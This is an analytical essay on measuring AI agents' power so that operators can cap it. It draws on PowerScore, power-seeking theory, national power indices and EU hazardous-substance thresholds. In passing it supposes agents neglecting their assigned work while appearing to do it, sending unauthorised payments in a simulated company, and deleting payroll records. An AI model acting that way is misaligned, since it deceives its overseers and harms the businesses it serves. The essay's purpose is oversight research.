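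Such differences are likely because the price depends on what a buyer expects to gain, the risk of being caught and how many other logins are for sale. Neither the buyer nor the seller bears the harm to patients. Price and damage may be more closely linked when criminals make money by threatening to cause the damage, since victims with more to lose may pay more. That reason doesn't apply to a buyer who wants to spy, or to an agent that causes damage by mistake.

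Valuing business systems by possible damage instead of price can change whether A or B ranks higher. With GPU-hours at $3.39 and each system valued at an invented black-market price of $1,000, A scores $42,695 and B scores $21,560. If each system is instead valued at a possible loss of $20,000, A scores $61,695 and B scores $78,560. The second pair of scores is still in dollars, but most of B's score now comes from an estimate of harm, as in scoring by worst use, and not from a market price.

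## PowerScore: weights from convertibility, and power as ability over many goals

A market price covers only conversion between money and something else, but an agent may also be able to turn contacts into access, or computing time into contacts. A score could therefore weight each resource by its convertibility, as PowerScore partly does. PowerScore belongs to the Delegation Risk Framework, a website that tries to quantify the risks of delegating tasks to AI systems, and has been online since late 2025 at the latest.

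*About This Site* names Ozzie Gooen as the main author, with substantial help from Anthropic's model Claude. Gooen's organisation, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on forecasting, according to Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen*. The site took a few days to write, and Gooen describes its formulas and numbers as "illustrative, not validated". They are still worth testing because they make two common ideas about power definite enough to check.

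### Two definitions and five scores

Gooen's *Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority* defines the power of an agent A in an environment E as

PowerScore(A, E) = average over goals G of OptimalValue(A, E, G).

OptimalValue is how well the agent can achieve a goal, and the average runs over a probability distribution of possible goals. The page then divides power into resources, capabilities, influence and optionality (the freedom to change course). For resources it gives a weighted sum:

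ResourcePower = w₁ × resource₁ + w₂ × resource₂ + …

Money gets a high weight because it converts into other resources. Gooen doesn't give the weights themselves or the function that combines the four components.

The influence component improves on a plain count of contacts. It multiplies each contact's trust in the agent by that contact's own power, then adds the results. One manager with a power of 50 and a trust of 0.8 adds 40 points, while a thousand strangers, each with a power of 1 and a trust of 0.01, add 10 in total. But the definition is circular, because the manager's power depends partly on who trusts the manager. If two agents each have 10 points before influence is added, a mutual trust of 0.5 raises both to 20 points, and a trust of 0.9 raises both to 100. At full trust, the equations have no solution.

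*Worked Examples* scores five systems out of 100, where the score stands for the share of human-achievable goals that a system could accomplish.

| System | Power score | Ratings behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | 1 | High for sorting email, low or zero for the rest |
| Calculator | 2 | High for mathematics, zero for the rest |
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | Superhuman at Go, zero for the rest |
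| GPT-4 | 35 | High for writing, medium for persuasion, zero for physical tasks |
| Hypothetical autonomous agent | 65 | High for thinking and tool use, medium or so for most others |

To produce these figures, Gooen rated each system on a short list of goal types, which differed from system to system, and then wrote down a score. Gooen didn't use a weighted sum, and the examples contain no weights, no amounts of money or computing time, and no distribution of goals.

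If zero, low, medium and high are scored as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the ratings average 20 out of 100 for the calculator, 60 for GPT-4 and 78 for the autonomous agent. Gooen's lower figures are reasonable judgements, since mathematics is a small part of what people can do. But the calculator's score of 2 then depends on Gooen's unstated opinion about how small that part is.

The framework's proposed power budget uses the scores to cap the power of each component of a system. Its growth model gives an agent with access to resources 1.6 times its original power after a year. Both uses need more than a judgement. A figure like 1.6 times only makes sense on a ratio scale, and ratings from zero to high can't show that an agent with 65 points has nearly twice the power of one with 35.

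### When conversion rates fix the weights

Conversion rates determine the weights completely in one case, when every resource converts into every other without loss and no round trip yields a profit. Suppose a GPU-hour can be bought or sold for $2 and, less realistically, an introduction to a new contact can be bought or sold for $10. One contact must then convert into exactly five GPU-hours. If it converted into six, an agent could buy a contact for $10, convert it into six GPU-hours, sell those for $12, and repeat.

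Without such loops, a score that gives a dollar one point must give a GPU-hour two points and a contact ten. Trading then leaves the agent's score unchanged. Convertibility alone doesn't justify a high weight per dollar. Money converts into everything, but a dollar has the lowest weight of the three because it buys only half a GPU-hour.

Real conversions lose value. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $2 and resells for $1, and let p be the number of dollars that the score counts for one GPU-hour. A trade alone shouldn't raise an agent's score, because the agent could already make that trade. Buying an hour for $2 doesn't raise the score if p is at most 2, and selling one for $1 doesn't raise it if p is at least 1. Any p from 1 to 2 meets both conditions, and the conversion rates don't determine which one to use.

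The choice of p can affect rankings even when holdings are tiny. An agent with $1.50 can't buy a GPU-hour, and an agent with a GPU-hour can't sell it for $1.50. The first agent ranks higher at p = 1.25, and the second ranks higher at p = 1.75.

Economists who study markets with transaction costs have worked out the general case. Kabanov (1999), in *Hedging and liquidation under transaction costs in currency markets*, modelled a trader who holds several currencies and pays to exchange them. Many earlier models expressed the trader's wealth as a single bank balance. In Kabanov's model, as Molitor explains in a dissertation, each holding stays in its own currency and no single number measures the trader's total wealth.

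A solvency test replaces it. *Consistent Price Systems under Model Uncertainty* (2014) defines a position as solvent if immediate exchanges at current rates can bring every holding to zero or above. One portfolio then ranks at least as high as another if the trader can exchange the first for the second without adding anything. This ordering is partial, meaning it leaves some pairs unranked. A reviewer of *Hedging and liquidation under transaction costs in currency markets* considered the partial ordering the key to Kabanov's approach.

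The ordering can also be described in terms of prices. In the simplest example, from Löhne's *On the dual of the solvency cone* (2016), a euro costs 130 Nepalese rupees to buy and sells for 110. Any value of the euro from 110 to 130 rupees is consistent with those rates. *Robust martingale selection problem and its connections to the no-arbitrage theory* (2018) illustrates the case of more assets, where each asset can have its own range between its selling and buying prices. A trader can exchange one portfolio for another exactly when the first is worth at least as much at every consistent set of prices.

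When exchange losses are small, it hardly matters which price a score uses. *American and Bermudan options in currency markets under proportional transaction costs* (2011) adds a fixed-rate fee to every exchange. If a GPU-hour is $2 before fees, a 10% fee raises the buying price to $2.20 and lowers the selling price to about $1.82. Buying GPU-hours and selling them back therefore returns about 83% of the money. A score that used $2 would be off by at most a tenth, which is probably accurate enough for many audits.

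### What A and B can turn into

Converting one resource into another lets us rank some bundles that we can't rank by dominance. If only money and computing count, A ranks above B at any value of a GPU-hour from $1 to $2. A can make up B's lead of 3,500 GPU-hours for $7,000, at $2 an hour, and still have $28,000 more than B.

Adding contacts can undo this. Suppose an introduction costs $20 and existing contacts can't be resold. A would need $38,000 to match B's extra 1,900 contacts, but it has only $28,000 left. B can't match A's money either, since selling all of its computing time would bring in only $4,000. Neither agent can turn its bundle into the other's, so ranking them requires choosing a value for a contact between $0 and $20.

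If an introduction costs less than $14.74, A could match B in money, computing and contacts. The earlier arithmetic gave the same break-even figure, but there the value of a contact was a matter of opinion. With conversion, an operator can look up what A would have to pay. B also has access to two more business systems, and if nobody will sell A that access, A can't match B however cheap the contacts are.

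### One measure or a family of measures

In *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids*, Fritz (2015) studied conversion for resources of any kind, including molecules and communication channels. The theory starts with which resources convert into which others and what happens when someone holds two of them together. Fritz defines a resource measure as any function that never goes up when one resource turns into another. He does not assign each resource a unique value at the start; lead, for example, is useful in batteries but also poisonous.

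A single measure can capture all conversions only if, for every pair of resources, at least one converts into the other. Otherwise, we need a family of measures such that one resource converts into another exactly when it scores at least as high on all of them. Such a family always exists, but a small one that is practical to compute may be hard to find.

Fritz also proves when one measure is enough for trade on a large scale. Assume that money can buy every resource and that an agent can discard anything it doesn't want. Then all additive measures agree, apart from the choice of unit, exactly when

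(best rate from money to x) × (best rate from x to money) = 1

for every resource x that has value. With computing at $2 to buy and $1 to sell, a dollar turns into half a GPU-hour and a GPU-hour into one dollar, so the product is ½. The condition fails. Fritz expects that resources which meet it are quite rare.

For money and computing, two measures are enough, one valuing a GPU-hour at $1 and the other at $2. An operator could report both figures for each agent. If four resources trade only through money and three of them have a price range, the family can need eight measures, one for each combination of high and low prices. The operator would then have more scores than resources, and might as well look at the bundle of resources directly.

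Some resources, like catalysts, help with a conversion without being used up. Fritz's theory allows for these, and access often works this way. An account with a cloud provider lets B turn its money into GPU-hours, and B still has the account afterwards. The same account would let A buy eight times as many hours, and it would do nothing for an agent with no money. A fixed weight for access can't represent the account's contribution, because that contribution depends on the rest of the bundle.

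### One-way trades, delays and limited supply

Many conversions run in only one direction. An agent can buy introductions through advertising or recruiters, but trust is hard to sell. The agent might borrow money from people who trust it, though probably only a few times before they stop trusting it. When a resource has a buying price but no resale value, its weight can be anything from zero up to that price. If nobody will sell a permission, its weight has no upper limit. Political scientists have a similar dispute about states, which they call the question of fungibility.

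The speed of conversion also matters. If a cloud provider takes three days to approve a large order, A's $40,000 can't buy any more computing time for a task due tonight, although it could buy a lot by the end of the month. Exchange rates can change over time in models like Kabanov's, so a score based on one would need a date or a deadline. Fritz's ordering records only whether a conversion is possible, but Fritz mentions speed as something a fuller theory should include.

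Prices can also depend on how much an agent buys. *Hedging of claims with physical delivery under convex transaction costs* (Pennanen, 2008) extended Kabanov's model to markets where large trades cost more per unit than small ones. If the first 1,000 GPU-hours cost $2 each and the next 1,000 cost $4 each, an agent with $6,000 can buy 2,000 hours. A score that used the $2 price throughout would overstate this as 3,000. The error grows with the agent's budget, so it is largest for the agents an operator would most want to limit.

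### Power as an average over goals

PowerScore's average over goals avoids setting a weight for each resource. The idea comes from Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which Gooen cites. In the simplest form, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains, the power of a situation s is

power(s) = average over reward functions R of V*_R(s),

where V*_R(s) is the value of the best plan that starts from s. That value adds up the rewards along the way and counts later ones for less. The average reflects uncertainty about which rewards the agent will turn out to pursue.

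Two goals illustrate this for A and B. The first is to open a shop, which costs $50,000, and the second is to train a model, which takes 5,000 GPU-hours. An agent with only part of the required money or compute achieves the same fraction of the goal. If the agents can't trade, A achieves 0.8 of the shop goal and 0.1 of the training goal, while B achieves 0.1 of the shop goal and 0.8 of the training goal.

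If q is the probability of the shop goal, A scores 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) and B scores 0.1q + 0.8(1 − q). A dollar adds q/50,000 to a score and a GPU-hour adds (1 − q)/5,000, so one GPU-hour counts as much as 10(1 − q)/q dollars.

| Probability of the shop goal | Agent A | Agent B | Dollars equal to one GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.66 | $40.00 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | $10.00 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.24 | $2.50 |

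Whoever assigns probabilities to the goals still sets the tradeoff rate between resources. They may not notice, because judging which goals are likely doesn't look like deciding what a GPU-hour is worth.

Trade changes the result, because the best plan for a goal may include buying or selling. If computing costs $2 an hour and resells at $1, A can buy the 4,500 hours it lacks and complete the training. B can complete it too, but even after selling all its computing time it has only $9,000, or 0.18 of the shop. A now scores at least as high as B whatever the probabilities are. In general, an agent that can quickly convert its bundle into another agent's can do at least as well as that agent on every goal. The probabilities decide the ranking only when neither agent can convert its bundle into the other's, for instance during a shortage of computing.

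A goal-based score can also represent complements, such as access to a payroll system and a contact who approves payments. Suppose a third goal, redirecting a payment, needs both and has a probability of 10%. An agent gains 0.1 points if it has both and none if it has only one.

The goals also produce diminishing returns. Once an agent has 5,000 GPU-hours, another hour doesn't help with the training goal. If a half-trained model were useless, the score would jump when the agent reached 5,000 hours and stay flat on either side. Gooen's framework has a term for complements, but that term multiplies an agent's power by its agency (how coherently it pursues a goal), not one resource by another.

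### The choices that remain

A goal-based score depends on how the designer lists the goals, even if every goal is equally probable. Suppose the designer replaces the training goal with three: training an image model, a speech model and a translation model. The probability of the shop goal falls from 50% to 25%, and the value of a GPU-hour rises from $10 to $30, even though neither agent has changed.

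Heitzig and Potham warn in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that the list of goals can distort the result or let someone manipulate it, because some goals come in many more variants than others and some are much broader. They consider making every possible state of the world model a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) had already rejected the use of single final states as goals, partly because refining the model would change the set of goals. If a modeller splits "the shop is open" into "open with a red sign" and "open with a blue sign", one goal becomes two, so the weighting depends on how much detail the modeller includes.

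Heitzig and Potham measure the power of humans, but their formula for one person shows what a goal-based score for any agent would have to settle. It is

power = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …),

where each C is the person's capability to attain one goal, from 0 to 1, and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1. The unit is the bit. Someone who can reliably attain any one of eight goals has three bits of power.

They derive this form from a set of requirements. One is that only the levels of capability matter, not which goals they belong to. That rules out explicit weights for goals, but the November 2026 follow-up, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, shows that the formula can be read as a probability of success with all goals equally likely. Another requirement is that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. PowerScore's average doesn't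 meet this requirement. If all goals are equally likely, adding two impossible goals to a list of two halves every agent's score. The ranking stays the same, but a fixed cap on the score would then allow each agent twice as much power as before.

The exponent ζ sets how much reliability counts. Suppose a specialist has capabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two goals, and a generalist has 0.5 on both. Their averages are equal, but at ζ = 2 the squared capabilities add up to 0.82 for the specialist and 0.50 for the generalist, so the specialist has more power. Heitzig and Potham require this preference because they think a choice between two certain outcomes gives a person more power than a choice between two coin tosses. The preference seems right for an operator who worries about an agent that can reliably do one harmful thing, though someone who worries about an agent that can try many things might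 disagree.

The same choice determines how one guaranteed outcome ranks against a coin toss between two, which the relabelling comparison in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* leaves open. With each outcome as a goal and ζ = 2, the guaranteed outcome gives 0 bits and the coin toss −1 bit. But the paper also considers a measure that averages, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent can give that set, and this measure scores both situations 0.5. Both measures are reasonable readings of "ability to bring things about", but they disagree even in this case with only two outcomes.

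Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. If a person fully controls which of k outcomes happens, the formula gives log₂ k bits. If the outcome is instead left to chance, with equal odds, the formula gives −log₂ k bits only when ζ = 2. This argument concerns the form of the scale and is not evidence of what makes an agent dangerous.

The score also has to account for delay. Their requirements don't fully determine how capability should shrink when a goal is further off, so they used a constant discount per step, which they call a pragmatic choice. At 0.9 per step, a goal that an agent is sure to reach after three steps counts as 0.73. This handles slow conversions better than fixed resource weights do, because money that takes three steps to become computing time automatically loses value, though the amount still depends on the discount someone picked.

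All capabilities in their formula run from 0 to 1, which keeps any single goal from dominating the others. The definition of PowerScore doesn't specify a scale for OptimalValue. If a designer scored the shop out of 1 and the training out of 10, the ranking would change as if the training were ten times as likely relative to the shop.

PowerScore assumes the agent follows the best possible plan. Heitzig and Potham instead use a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes, and in that model more options can mean less power. In one of their examples, a person choosing from a menu sometimes makes the wrong choice. Power is highest at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β (beta) measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options. For limiting an AI agent, assuming the best possible plan is more cautious, because an operator may later give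 the same money and permissions to a better model.

Exact calculation is feasible only for small world models, and Heitzig and Potham leave methods for larger ones to later work. An operator with a deployed agent would have to estimate the result, as Gooen did, or test the agent on a sample of goals, and the choice of sample would again set the weights. Heitzig and Potham suggest that, instead of treating goals equally, an AI could assign them probabilities and update these as it learns what people want. An operator who wants to limit damage has a reason to weight goals by harm as well as likelihood. If only the most harmful goal counts, the average over goals becomes a score for worst-case use.

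## National power indices and the AI Power Disparity Index

Political scientists tried to measure the power of states with one number long before anyone tried it with AI agents. Soldiers, steel and city dwellers have no common unit, and neither do dollars and permissions. But for states, researchers can check a score against about two centuries of data on wars and disputes.

### Six world shares with equal weights

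The most widely used score is the Composite Index of National Capability, which J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published in 1972. The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* lists its six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A state's score is the average of its shares of the six world totals, so it runs from 0 to 1.

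Here are two invented states.

| Share of world total | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 18% | 4% |
| Urban population | 20% | 6% |
| Iron and steel | 50% | 5% |
| Energy | 25% | 16% |
| Military spending | 12% | 38% |
| Military personnel | 10% | 6% |
| Average | 22.5% | 12.5% |

X scores 0.225 and Y scores 0.125, so X has 1.8 times Y's capability, or 64% of the pair's combined total. Y spends more than three times as much on its armed forces, but X's lead in steel alone outweighs that. Y would score higher only if military spending were weighted more than about 3.3 times as heavily as each other component.

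The world totals act as hidden weights, as the random player's results did in MACHIAVELLI. If the world makes 2 billion tons of steel and spends $2 trillion on armed forces, a ton of steel counts as much as $1,000 of military spending. If military spending rises to $3 trillion, a ton counts as much as $1,500. The index also counts city dwellers twice, under total and urban population. In a world of 8 billion people, half of them urban, an extra city dweller adds about three times as much to a state's score as an extra villager.

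The same method can make the ranking of two AI agents depend on a third. If an operator has only Agents A and B, A's average share of the four resources is 32% and B's is 68%. If the operator then adds Agent C, which has no money but has 100,000 GPU-hours, access to 50 systems and 50,000 contacts, B's shares of computing, access and contacts fall to almost zero, while A still has 89% of the money. A now scores 23% and B scores 6%, although their resources haven't changed. Multiplying the shares instead of averaging them would avoid this reversal, and a geometric version of the national index has existed since 2004.

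### Sixty-nine formulas

Höhn (2011), in the University of Hamburg dissertation *Geopolitics and the Measurement of National Power*, collected all 69 formulas for national power that could be found and used for calculation. The first dates from 1741 and the rest from 1936 to 2010. In 73% of them, or about 50, the weights are arbitrary. Another 17% take their weights entirely from mathematical or statistical procedures, and 10% use surveys of how people perceive power.

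Neither statistical weighting nor surveys necessarily measure what a resource can achieve. A statistical procedure might give more weight to indicators that rise and fall together, but population and energy use can do that without helping a country win a dispute. Surveys capture reputation, which matters in diplomacy but may be out of date or wrong.

Adding more indicators doesn't solve the problem of choosing weights. Höhn found that the average number of variables per formula rose from 13 before the internet to 28 afterwards, and that the longest formula has 236. A weighted sum of 236 variables sets a tradeoff rate for each of 27,730 pairs, and probably no one has checked them all.

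Designers often check the final ranking instead. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, writes that designers of aggregate measures choose and weight variables essentially arbitrarily and then rely on a subjective "smell test". If the ranking looks wrong, they can change the weights until it looks right. This at least catches absurd results for states, since most people have some idea which states are powerful. Operators have much less basis for judging whether an agent with $40,000 should rank above one with 2,000 contacts.

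Errors in the data can also carry over into a score. When Nigeria updated the basis of its economic statistics in 2014, its recorded gross domestic product (GDP) grew by 89% overnight. Kitchen points out that many formulas would treat Nigeria as almost twice as powerful. Military spending has a similar weakness because it measures what a state puts in, so cost overruns, corruption and veterans' pensions all raise it without adding military capability. Likewise, an agent that wastes half of its GPU-hours would look stronger than one that does the same work efficiently.

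### Whether power works like money

A resource is fungible if its owner can use it for many purposes, as with money. If power were fungible among states, the choice of weights would matter less, because a state could use plenty of one resource to make up for a lack of another.

Several political scientists have compared power to money. George Catlin argued in 1927 that politics could not become a science without a numerical unit of value like money in economics. In 1963 Singer, who later helped create the Composite Index, wrote that power is to political scientists what money is to economists. Karl Deutsch and Talcott Parsons went further and described power as a currency that circulates through politics.

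Baldwin, in *Money and Power* (1971), replied that the economic counterpart of political power is purchasing power, the ability to get someone to sell, rather than money. Money is a resource, while power is a relation in which one party gets another to do something it would not otherwise do. Even if Robinson Crusoe had saved coins from the wreck, he would have had no purchasing power until Friday arrived, because there was no one to sell him anything.

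Money is neither necessary nor sufficient for purchasing power. An honest face, a good reputation or an acquaintance with the seller can sometimes work almost as well. Money is also limited in scope (what it can buy) and domain (who will accept it). It generally can't buy nerve gas or certain kinds of friendship, and an American quarter won't work in a French vending machine. Baldwin concludes that "moneyness" is a matter of degree. A resource has more of it when it gets results more reliably and works on more things and people.

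If Agent A's $40,000 is on a card that only three suppliers accept, it gives A far less power than $40,000 in an ordinary bank account, but a score that counts only dollars treats the two as equal. An operator can reduce an agent's power without cutting its budget by restricting what the money can buy and from whom.

Kitchen argues that analysts could add up national power if states could easily convert resources into one another, or if a single issue dominated world politics, so that every resource could be weighted by its effect on that issue. Neither condition holds, because most resources convert poorly and states want many different things. Analysts also have no common standard for comparing unconverted resources. Kitchen calls the idea of a single quantity of national power a category mistake.

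The second condition is easier to meet for some AI agents than for states. An agent that runs a vending machine has one assigned aim, so an operator who only wants to predict its profit could weight each resource by its effect on profit. Those weights don't work for an operator who worries about what the agent might do outside its assignment. Kitchen accepts that fungibility and aggregation become smaller problems as an assessment narrows, and recommends assessing domains such as military and economic competition separately, each with its own data.

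### Using an aggregate to study broad patterns

The best case for an aggregate score comes from research on wars in general. A researcher comparing thousands of pairs of states over two centuries can't study the armies, alliances and terrain of each pair, as a historian of a single war could, but a rough score may be enough to show whether equally matched states fight more often. Despite the criticisms above, Kitchen considers aggregate power a useful baseline for building theories of this kind, but objects to governments using it to choose policies.

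*The Balance of Power and War* adds that the common measures of national power correlate strongly with one another, so swapping one for another usually makes little difference. This is more reassuring for averages over many states than for any particular pair, since strongly correlated measures can still disagree about which of two similar states is stronger.

Broad patterns can also change with the outcome being measured. The same chapter uses the Composite Index to test whether power imbalances lead to conflict. In an analysis of which state in a pair starts a confrontation, the stronger state is more likely to. In an analysis of only whether a confrontation begins, unequal pairs have fewer. The chapter treats these results as support for opposing theories, although both patterns could be real if stronger states start most of the few confrontations that unequal pairs have. In both analyses,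 the balance of power barely changes the predicted chance of conflict.

An operator with a thousand agents in some ways resembles the researcher more than the government. A rough score could show whether the agents' average power is growing from month to month, even if it often ranks individual agents wrongly. It would be a poor basis for deciding whether to give a particular agent access to payroll.

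### Learning the weights from who won

Researchers who want to predict who wins disputes can estimate the weights from past disputes instead of choosing them. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, first tested the standard capability ratio, which compares two states' scores on the Composite Index. They found it "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which states threaten or use force.

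They then built a better score from the same data, as their *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power* describes. They combined the records behind the Composite Index with a dataset of militarised disputes and filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which produces several complete datasets, each with its own plausible values in place of the missing ones. They trained an ensemble of machine-learning models on these datasets and combined the models' predictions.

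The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score is essentially the probability that state A would win a fight against state B. Carroll and Kenkel report that it predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio. Both measures use the same underlying data, so the ratio fails at least partly because its equal-weight average discards useful information.

However, this order-of-magnitude gain is relative to the ratio, which predicted very poorly. If the ratio had cut prediction error by 1% compared with guessing, a tenfold improvement would cut it by only 10%. Learned weights can be much better than arbitrary ones and still predict individual disputes poorly.

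The new score also changed some results. When Carroll and Kenkel used it to repeat a 2008 study of war and bargaining, they found, contrary to the original conclusion, that conflict is always most likely when the state that benefits least from the current arrangement has most of the power. In 18 other studies that used power as a control variable, the new score usually fitted the data better, including data not used to fit the models. These findings weaken the argument that any reasonable aggregate is good enough for studying broad patterns.

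A learned score can let the weight of each resource vary. Extra troops might help a state with plenty of steel more than one with little, and the value of both might depend on the opponent. But this flexibility means the score describes pairs of states, so it can imply that A would probably beat B, B would probably beat C, and C would probably beat A. No ranking of the three fits all of those predictions.

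Past outcomes can also mislead. Kitchen warns against confusing power with its successful use. The United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, but few would conclude that it was less powerful than North Vietnam. A probability estimated from many disputes allows for some surprises like this, but it can't correct the bias that arises when some disputes never happen. Weak states may give way before a dispute they are sure to lose, so the record may contain too few of the mismatches in which resources matter most.

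### What an outcome record for AI agents would need

An outcome record for AI agents would have to show what agents with different bundles of resources achieved. Every model in Vending-Bench starts with the same bundle, so the results can't show whether an extra contact is worth more than an extra GPU-hour.

Logs from deployed agents contain different bundles of resources, but operators don't assign these at random. They probably give payroll access to agents that they trust and watch closely. If those agents rarely cause trouble, a model trained on the logs might predict that giving an agent payroll access makes it safer.

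An experiment could avoid this by giving the same AI model randomly chosen bundles in a simulated company and measuring how often it reaches a test goal, such as sending an unauthorised payment. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Bundle | Runs in which the payment goes through |
|---|---|
| Basic bundle | 2% |
| Basic bundle and extra computing | 3% |
| Basic bundle and payment access | 10% |
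| Basic bundle, extra computing and payment access | 30% |

Adding the two separate gains to the starting rate would give 11% for the last row, but the actual rate is 30%. Computing and payment access are therefore complements, which a weighted sum would not reflect. The choice of test goal would still affect the weights, as it does in PowerScore.

Rare disasters are harder to learn from. If 300 test runs produce no disasters, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% per run at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 runs in deployment would produce about 100 disasters. With no disasters on record, the tests also could not be used to work out which resource to weight more heavily.

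Wars may also change in ways that past data don't capture. Even if a model predicts old disputes that were left out of its training data, it can still fail on a new kind of war. The textbook chapter uses capability data that go back to 1816, and a ton of steel may well have counted for more in a war of battleships than it does in one of drones and software.

AI models change much faster than armies do. If the agents in a record were bad at persuading people, the learned weight for contacts would be low. A better persuader could then receive 2,000 contacts with hardly any effect on its score. An operator could rerun the experiments for each new model, and go back to relying on judgement for any bundle much larger than those tested, where the learned weights may be unreliable.

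### Subtracting what it costs to keep going

The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in 2018 that most indices are flawed because they count gross resources. A state has to spend some of its resources on feeding, policing and protecting its own people, and an inefficient state needs more resources to produce the same result. Beckley therefore measures net resources, or what remains after production, welfare and security costs.

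CounterPunch (2019) gives Beckley's example of the war between China and Japan from 1937 to 1939. China had a larger population, a sizeable economy and a big army, but Japan's industry was more than three times as productive and Japan had more net resources. According to the same column, Beckley found that net resources usually predict the outcomes of wars. The outcome in this example depends heavily on the date chosen, because Japan was winning in 1939 but surrendered in 1945, after the war had drawn in other powers.

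Few states publish accounts of their net resources, so Beckley approximates them by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. *The Balance of Power and War* describes another measure, surplus domestic product, which subtracts the minimum cost of keeping the population alive from GDP. The table compares the two measures for invented states, with subsistence set at $1,000 per person.

| | State P | State Q |
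|---|---|---|
| GDP | $10 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Population | 1 billion | 100 million |
| GDP per person | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| GDP × GDP per person (P = 100) | 100 | 250 |
| GDP minus subsistence | $9.0 trillion | $4.9 trillion |

Q is well ahead by the first method and P by the second, although both methods are meant to allow for the burden of a large population. The first method is equivalent to GDP squared divided by population, so at a given GDP each additional person lowers a state's score, whereas in the Composite Index each one raises it.

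An AI agent also uses up resources to operate. If Agent B needs 3,800 of its 4,000 GPU-hours for its assigned work and Agent A needs 50 of its 500, B has 200 hours to spare and A has 450. A therefore leads in spare compute as well as in money.

But an agent can neglect its assigned work more easily than a state can stop feeding its people. If B drops its duties, all 4,000 hours become available for other uses. Net resources are a good guide to what an agent could do on the side while still appearing to do its job. To set an upper limit on the damage it could do, an operator should subtract only the computing the agent needs to run.

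### Power between pairs of actors

The AI Power Disparity Index is a proposal to measure how AI changes the power of companies, governments and other groups. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), start from the same relational view of power as Baldwin. They call it futile to look for a single absolute measure of, say, a technology company's total power over governments, organisations and individuals. They propose to describe each relation between an actor A and an actor B along six dimensions:

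- **bases**, the resources that A can draw on, such as data or money
- **means**, the ways in which A can use them, such as funding research or passing a law
- **scope**, the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect
- **degree**, how much A can change the probability of each action in that scope
- **cost to A** of exerting the influence
- **cost to B** of responding to it

The four groups in the proposal are academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. They form 12 one-way relations with six entries each, or 72 entries in total. If the index divided the technology sector into ten actors, as Kim and colleagues suggest it could, there would be 156 relations and 936 entries. Some entries would be lists, because the scope can include many actions, each with its own degree.

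Describing an AI agent's power by its bases, means, scope and degree gives much more information than counting its contacts. Suppose an agent emails a bookkeeper to request a payment. Its bases are an email account and a history of correct invoices, and its means is the request. The scope is the bookkeeper's decision to pay. If the email raises the chance of payment from 5% to 60%, the degree is 55 percentage points. The operator can use this breakdown to see which part of the relation to change. For example, requiring the bookkeeper to phone the supplier before paying might cut the degree to 10 points without removing the contact.

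Kim and colleagues say that one could in theory combine an actor's relations into an overall power profile, but warn that the dimensions may not be comparable. Their sample diagram already relies on some comparison. It draws an arrow for each relation, coloured by the dominant dimension, and determining whether bases or means dominate requires putting both on a common scale.

One dimension, the cost to B, also has two conflicting definitions. The list of dimensions defines it as the cost of complying with A's demands, but the accompanying diagram defines it as the cost of refusing them. A high cost of refusing gives A more power. A high cost of complying makes B more likely to resist, though it also shows greater influence by A if B complies anyway. Anyone choosing a weight for this dimension would first have to decide whether it should count for or against A's power.

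The proposal recommends settling such questions with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views after each one. Anonymity matters because the experts would come from groups with power over one another, and academics who depend on a company's funding might not contradict its staff in an open meeting. The method can produce agreement on weights, but the agreed weights can be wrong. The proposal has no computed scores, so nobody can yet test it against outcomes the way Carroll and Kenkel tested the capability ratio.

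Kim and colleagues want an index partly because simple figures influence policy, and they cite the Human Development Index as one that widened attention beyond income. Kitchen fears this same influence because officials with a score and a reason to act on it may start to treat improving the score as the goal. The plan to publish power profiles, figures for each pair and a written report together partly addresses this concern, though hurried readers may still look only at the most condensed version.

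The relational approach has a larger gap when applied to AI agents. Kim and colleagues define power as a relation among human actors and leave aside the power of algorithms themselves. An operator could extend the definition to cover an agent's influence over people, but it would still miss actions that require nobody's cooperation, such as using administrator access to delete a company's payroll records.

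## Worst-case weights: the rules for mixed hazardous substances

A worst-case score weights each resource by the most harm a given amount of it could do, so it would count an agent's ability to delete payroll records. Regulators already treat chemicals and radioactive materials in much the same way, and they have a rule for sites that hold several kinds at once.

### Adding fractions of a threshold

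The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III, covers industrial sites that hold dangerous substances. An annex gives most substances two thresholds in tonnes. A site that reaches the lower threshold for any substance is lower-tier, and one that reaches the higher threshold is upper-tier and has stricter duties. In the UK, upper-tier sites must produce a safety report (Mallafrè Garcia, Fraser and Wilday, *COMAH 2015*, 2015).

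A site could keep every substance just below its threshold and still be very dangerous. When no single substance reaches its threshold, the directive "shall apply to lower-tier establishments if the sum"

q₁/QL₁ + q₂/QL₂ + q₃/QL₃ + …

The rules cover a site if the sum q1/QL1 + q2/QL2 + ... is at least 1, where each q is the amount of one substance and each QL is its lower-tier threshold. A second sum, with the upper-tier thresholds, identifies upper-tier sites.

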